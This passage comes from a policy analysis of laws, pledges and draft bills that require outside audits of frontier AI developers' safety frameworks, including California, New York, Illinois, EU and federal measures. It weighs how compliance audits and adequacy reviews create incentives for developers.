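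The clearest figure on results comes from a different kind of programme, Anthropic's Fellows Program, which gives participants funding and mentorship for projects that follow Anthropic's research priorities. Anthropic reports that over 80% of past participants produced papers, but this figure does not show how many of the papers tested a claim that Anthropic had published.

Developers could publish the number of applications, approvals and resulting papers, and say how many of the papers tested one of their claims. Figures on what rejected applicants went on to publish would be just as useful, because some applicants would run their tests without the programme. Suppose a company approves 100 proposals to test its claims and 30 lead to published tests. If 20 of every 100 similar applicants publish a test after being turned down, the programme has produced only about ten extra tests.

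## Pledges and laws that call for outside audits

Developers decide whom to admit to their access programmes and which evaluators to invite inside. A law requiring outside audits would take away some of that choice. By December 2026 one US state had enacted such a law, and a bill in Congress would go further. The history of these measures offers some evidence on whether companies' published safety frameworks delayed compulsory audits or made them easier to introduce.

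### Audit clauses that lawmakers dropped

California's SB 1047, which the state legislature passed in August 2024, would have made developers of the largest models hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. His main objection was that the bill singled out models by size and cost instead of by how people used them, so the veto is weak evidence of his views on outside audits.

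Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, recommended that developers disclose more and that third parties verify what they disclose, with a safe harbour for outside researchers. The experts reasoned that companies know the most about their own products but have reasons to withhold bad news, as tobacco companies did. On this view, outside verification depends on disclosure and makes it more credible.

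The next month the sponsor of a new California bill, SB 53, added a clause requiring yearly audits from 2030. Legislators removed it in early September, days before Anthropic endorsed the bill, and Newsom signed the rest. New York's RAISE Act also called for yearly audits when its sponsors introduced it in March 2025, but not when the legislature passed it in June. Technology companies had complained that compulsory audits were burdensome. After SB 1047 failed, the sponsors of both bills probably gave up the audits to save the disclosure rules.

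Published frameworks may help explain why the disclosure rules survived. The leading companies already had frameworks, so a law that made them publish one required little extra work, and Anthropic said in its endorsement that SB 53 would formalise what it and others were already doing. The frameworks could also have let legislators settle for disclosure when they might otherwise have insisted on audits, though without the frameworks they might just as easily have passed no law.

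### What the laws and pledges require

| Instrument | Outside check | What the outsider judges | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | None required | – | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | None required | – | Enacted; takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly audit | Whether the developer complied with the law | Enacted; audits start in January 2028 |
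| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Evaluation of the riskiest models, with exceptions | The model's dangers | Voluntary; in use since 2025 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Yearly audit, and continuing review of the largest developers | Compliance with the framework, and whether the framework is adequate | A bill; apparently not yet law |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Periodic evaluation | The developer and its models | A draft that Anthropic has said it will revise |
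| White House accord | Outside auditor or evaluator | Whether the company's controls work as intended | Signed in September 2026; voluntary |

SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they use outside evaluators, and to report how far those evaluators were involved in assessing each new model. A developer can meet the second requirement by reporting that no outsiders were involved, so readers would at least know that there had been no outside check.

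Illinois was the first US state to require yearly independent audits of frontier developers, according to the law firm Cooley. Its law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. The auditor must judge whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, assess its internal controls and identify any material deviations. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

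Developers can voluntarily sign the EU code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. They can also skip it if they searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found none. The second exception is practical because there are few evaluators, but a shortage could excuse every developer at once. It also gives companies a reason to search less thoroughly. Meta declined to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

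An evaluator under the EU code tests the model, while an auditor under the Illinois law mostly examines the company's conduct. Neither check can replace the other, because a company might follow every procedure in its framework and still release a dangerous model, or break several of its own rules and release a harmless one.

### How a compliance audit rewards vague promises

The Illinois law requires developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so much of the audit will compare a company's conduct with promises it wrote itself. Cooley lists subjects the framework must cover, including thresholds for catastrophic risk, but developers have considerable freedom to decide how strict their promises are.

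In this example with invented numbers, a developer makes ten promises in its framework. Each year, it has a 10% chance of breaking each specific promise, independently of the others, but it cannot break a vague one, such as a promise to "consider" delaying a release. An adverse audit finding costs it $10 million in fines and lost business. The last column adds a reviewer who judges the framework itself and criticises 80% of vague frameworks and, by mistake, 10% of specific ones. Each criticism also costs the developer $10 million.

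| Framework | Chance of breaking at least one promise | Expected cost with a compliance audit only | Expected cost with both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten specific promises | 65% | $6.5 million | $7.5 million |
| Two specific promises, eight vague ones | 19% | $1.9 million | $9.9 million |

With only a compliance audit, the developer saves $4.6 million by writing a vague framework and gets a clean report more often. Readers who treated clean reports as evidence of safety would then prefer the company that promised less. The second check reverses the incentive, but only because the reviewer is fairly good at recognising vagueness. If the reviewer criticised fewer than about 56% of vague frameworks, the developer would still do better to write a vague one.

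Auditors can reduce the problem by ignoring trivial lapses, which the Illinois standard of substantial compliance encourages. If only serious lapses counted and each promise had a 2% chance of one, the specific framework would fail 18% of the time and the vague one 4%. The developer would then save about $1.4 million by choosing the vague framework.

If xAI removed the capability thresholds from its draft framework to avoid being held to them, then developers do respond to pressures of this kind. A compliance auditor would also have had trouble settling whether OpenAI broke its framework, because the answer depended on what an ambiguous phrase meant. The auditor could have reported the ambiguity, but could not have said whether OpenAI's reading made the framework too weak.

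### The FRONTIER Act's two checks

On 23 July 2026, Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced a federal bill that separates these two questions. It had five original cosponsors, including Democrat Lori Trahan (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Its provisions come from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026).

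The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would require a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year to judge whether it had followed its own framework. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the developer could not make payment depend on the result. The auditor would see unredacted documents, but the developer could require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies.

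A very large developer would also have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Department of Commerce. The organisation would judge whether the framework and the company's broader risk management were adequate. It would report at least every six months and cover models the company uses only internally.

| | Compliance audit | Adequacy review |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Did the developer do what it promised? | Was what it promised, and did, enough? |
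| Revenue over the past three years | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| AI spending over the past three years | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Who may do it | A competent, independent third party | A body licensed by the Department of Commerce |
| Frequency | Yearly | Continuing, with reports at least every six months |

The reviewer would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not hide an unfavorable one. The developer would have 14 days to say what it would do about any recommendations, and the reviewer would have seven more days to say whether that was enough. The developer would then publish a summary and a redacted report and explain the redactions. Federal officials, and state attorneys general who had opted in, could ask the department to review a redaction they thought too broad. METR had no such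 help when Anthropic redacted most of its key evidence in November 2026.

An adverse opinion would not by itself stop a release. The bill sets fines for developers that fail to hire a reviewer, give it access or respond to its report, but later regulations would specify when developers must take corrective action. If the reviewer found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend or restrict the model. For less urgent weaknesses, the review's effect would depend largely on whether customers, insurers and officials acted on the published findings. So far, companies have made few visible responses to adverse findings.

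Under another provision, the government would set minimum requirements for frameworks. This would make the compliance audit more useful, even for developers too small for an adequacy review, because they could no longer set the entire standard they are audited against. Regulators would have to write specific requirements, though, or the rules would be as vague as the frameworks.

### What an adequacy review costs

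Money is probably a smaller obstacle than the shortage of qualified auditors who do not already work for a developer. Brundage and colleagues estimate that demanding continuous audits cost several million dollars a year. For a developer that spends $10 billion on AI over three years, a $5 million review would be about 0.15% of its annual AI spending.

A larger drawback is the amount of judgement involved. The FRONTIER Act treats risk management as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $50 billion and a catastrophe would do $5 trillion of damage. The model passes if the chance of catastrophe is below 1%. One honest reviewer might put the chance at 0.3% and another at 3%, so they would reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence. It is much easier for a compliance auditor to check whether a company ran a promised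 test.

Judgement also gives developers a reason to look for a lenient reviewer. Developers would still choose their reviewers from the licensed bodies, much as plants in Gujarat chose their auditors. Licensing rules would cover conflicts of interest and funding, but official standards did not stop the Gujarat auditors from reporting false readings. The bill's best protection may be the department's power to order a further assessment to reproduce or validate a reviewer's findings. This would resemble the unannounced re-checks in the Gujarat experiment if the department used it often enough for reviewers to expect it.

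Other penalties would do less to keep reviewers honest. A reviewer could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had flagged the problem and the developer had ignored it. But catastrophes are rare, so many bad reviewers would never be caught this way. The bill also protects reviewers from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except where wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Few organisations would take the work without that protection, because no reviewer could pay for a disaster that killed thousands of people. But it would also leave the people harmed with little recourse against a careless reviewer.

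A favourable opinion from an official reviewer might also discourage other checks, just as an invited review could. The bill exempts the reports the department holds from freedom-of-information requests, so outsiders would have to rely on the redacted versions.

### Whether anyone can carry out the audits

NetChoice, a technology trade association, thinks even compliance audits are premature. In its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (May 2026), it argued that there were no recognised standards for auditing frontier models, no certified auditors and no agreed method. Yet developers would face fines of up to $3 million for failing to comply. It also objected that auditors could not apply terms such as "unreasonable" risk, and warned that audits would become "theater". It asked Illinois to remove the audit clause, or at least to study first whether the necessary standards and evaluators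 could exist.

The objection is partly right. Brundage and colleagues support audits, but they also say that only a few reviews have reached even their lowest grade. Without agreed standards, an auditor could pass a weak company or fail a sound one, and readers might not know. NetChoice's point about undefined terms also supports clearer rules, since an auditor can test a precise promise without first deciding what counts as reasonable.

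But "no credible ecosystem" is too strong, since METR had already reviewed Anthropic's risk reports and examined four companies at once. The law also gave auditors and companies about 19 months from NetChoice's testimony to prepare. Waiting is also risky, because evaluators have little reason to train staff and agree on methods until someone has to buy audits. OpenAI will have to comply with SB 315 and supported it, which is some evidence that compliance is possible. Its support is weaker evidence that the audits will be demanding, because a large company might welcome a rule that it expects to meet easily and that puts the same burden on its competitors.

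The FRONTIER Act partly accommodates NetChoice's position. Developers would have to hire an adequacy reviewer starting a year after the department first licensed a body with capacity for the work. They could not be fined for failing to hire a reviewer that did not exist, but if no applicant qualified, the duty would never begin. The yearly compliance audit has no such condition. If the bill had become law on 1 January 2027, the first compliance audits would have been due on 1 January 2028, the day the Illinois audits begin. The first adequacy reviews would probably not have been due before mid-2028.

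Congress may not act that quickly. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September. The FRONTIER Act appears to have been one of them, and it does not seem to have become law by early December. If it passes, it would bar states, with some exceptions, from regulating outside audits of catastrophic risk, so it could replace the Illinois audit before anyone had carried one out.

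### Anthropic's draft and the White House accord

Critics fear that weaker measures will replace stronger ones. In October 2026 Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress. Under the bill, independent evaluators would register with the Department of Commerce and periodically evaluate a developer and its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Developers could pay the evaluators as long as payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk, the same limit as in the FRONTIER Act.

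The evaluators would be registered, so the government would know who they are, but unlike the FRONTIER Act's adequacy reviewers, they would not need a licence. A licence requirement lets the government refuse evaluators that lack skill or independence. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). The FRONTIER Act uses the same figures, so much of the disagreement concerns who judges the risk and how quickly the government can act.

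*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that Anthropic's draft bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could forestall stronger regulation while Congress was unusually willing to act. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft put proposals the company had already published into legislative language and did not include everything it wanted in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, was not reassured, since legislators may treat a bill that a company circulates as the company's request and bargain down from there. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since said it will revise part of the draft.

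The draft would make outside evaluation compulsory, so it does not show a company trying to avoid evaluation. Compared with no federal law, it could increase checking, unless it overrode the Illinois audit. It would probably reduce checking if it displaced the FRONTIER Act.

The White House accord raises the same worry more directly because it is voluntary. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page agreement. Each company promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the results. The outside auditor or evaluator is to assess whether the controls "are operating as intended" (quoted in Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026).

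The audit checks compliance with the company's own intentions, so an auditor could confirm that a weak monitoring system worked exactly as designed. The clause also has the auditors report to the board committee and does not mention publication, so a company could keep its promise without giving the public any information from the audit.

Some evidence suggests the accord could reduce pressure for laws. In experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, voluntary programmes weakened support for regulation most when a whole industry joined, and almost every leading US developer signed the accord. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described the accord as making self-regulation Washington's response to a run of AI safety failures. Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Anthropic's chief executive,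 Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start".

However, the accord says that it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The administration was already reluctant to regulate. On the day of the accord, Trump promised never to stifle the technology, and the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). The accord may therefore have filled a gap that no federal law was about to fill. It also helps supporters of compulsory audits make their case, because the companies can hardly call outside audits impossible after promising to arrange them.

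Companies that made earlier commitments to the White House did not reliably publish evidence that they had kept them. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the new accord, but Rugaber and colleagues quote critics who doubted that self-policing could work without regulation and legal liability.

### What the order of events can show

Demand for audits continued after companies began publishing safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first major framework in 2023, legislators passed an audit requirement in 2024, and others kept proposing audits after it failed to become law. Later bills also built on the frameworks. Both the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act require developers to publish a framework and have an outsider compare their conduct with it. Such an audit would be hard to design if no company had ever written a framework.

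The laws also seem to follow what leading companies already do. Companies began publishing frameworks in 2023, and California and New York required them in 2025. Anthropic invited METR to review a risk report in 2025, and Illinois required audits in 2026. If this pattern is causal, voluntary practice makes laws easier to pass by showing that a requirement is workable and leaving fewer companies with a reason to oppose it. But the pattern rests on two cases, and it would also appear if companies could block any requirement they had not already accepted.

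Whether disclosure laws have delayed audits is harder to establish. The Illinois law will start audits in 2028, which is later than SB 1047 would have (2026) but earlier than the clause that California dropped from SB 53 (2030). The Illinois audits will cover many of the same companies as that clause, and anyone in California will be able to read the published versions. California might also have enacted no disclosure law if its legislators had insisted on audits.

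Other changes could explain why Illinois succeeded where California and New York had not. Models became much more capable between 2024 and 2026, and several serious incidents drew attention to them. More evaluators had also shown that they could do audits. These changes might eventually have led to audit laws regardless of what the companies published.

Records of the negotiations would be better evidence than the dates. Disclosure probably helped displace audits if legislators or lobbyists argued in 2025 that audits were unnecessary because companies already published frameworks, but probably did not if they talked mainly about cost and the shortage of auditors. Researchers could compare letters, testimony and successive drafts from several states, and count how often each argument appeared just before legislators removed an audit clause. This would still only show the reasons people gave,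 and a company that disliked audits might use whichever argument seemed most likely to work.
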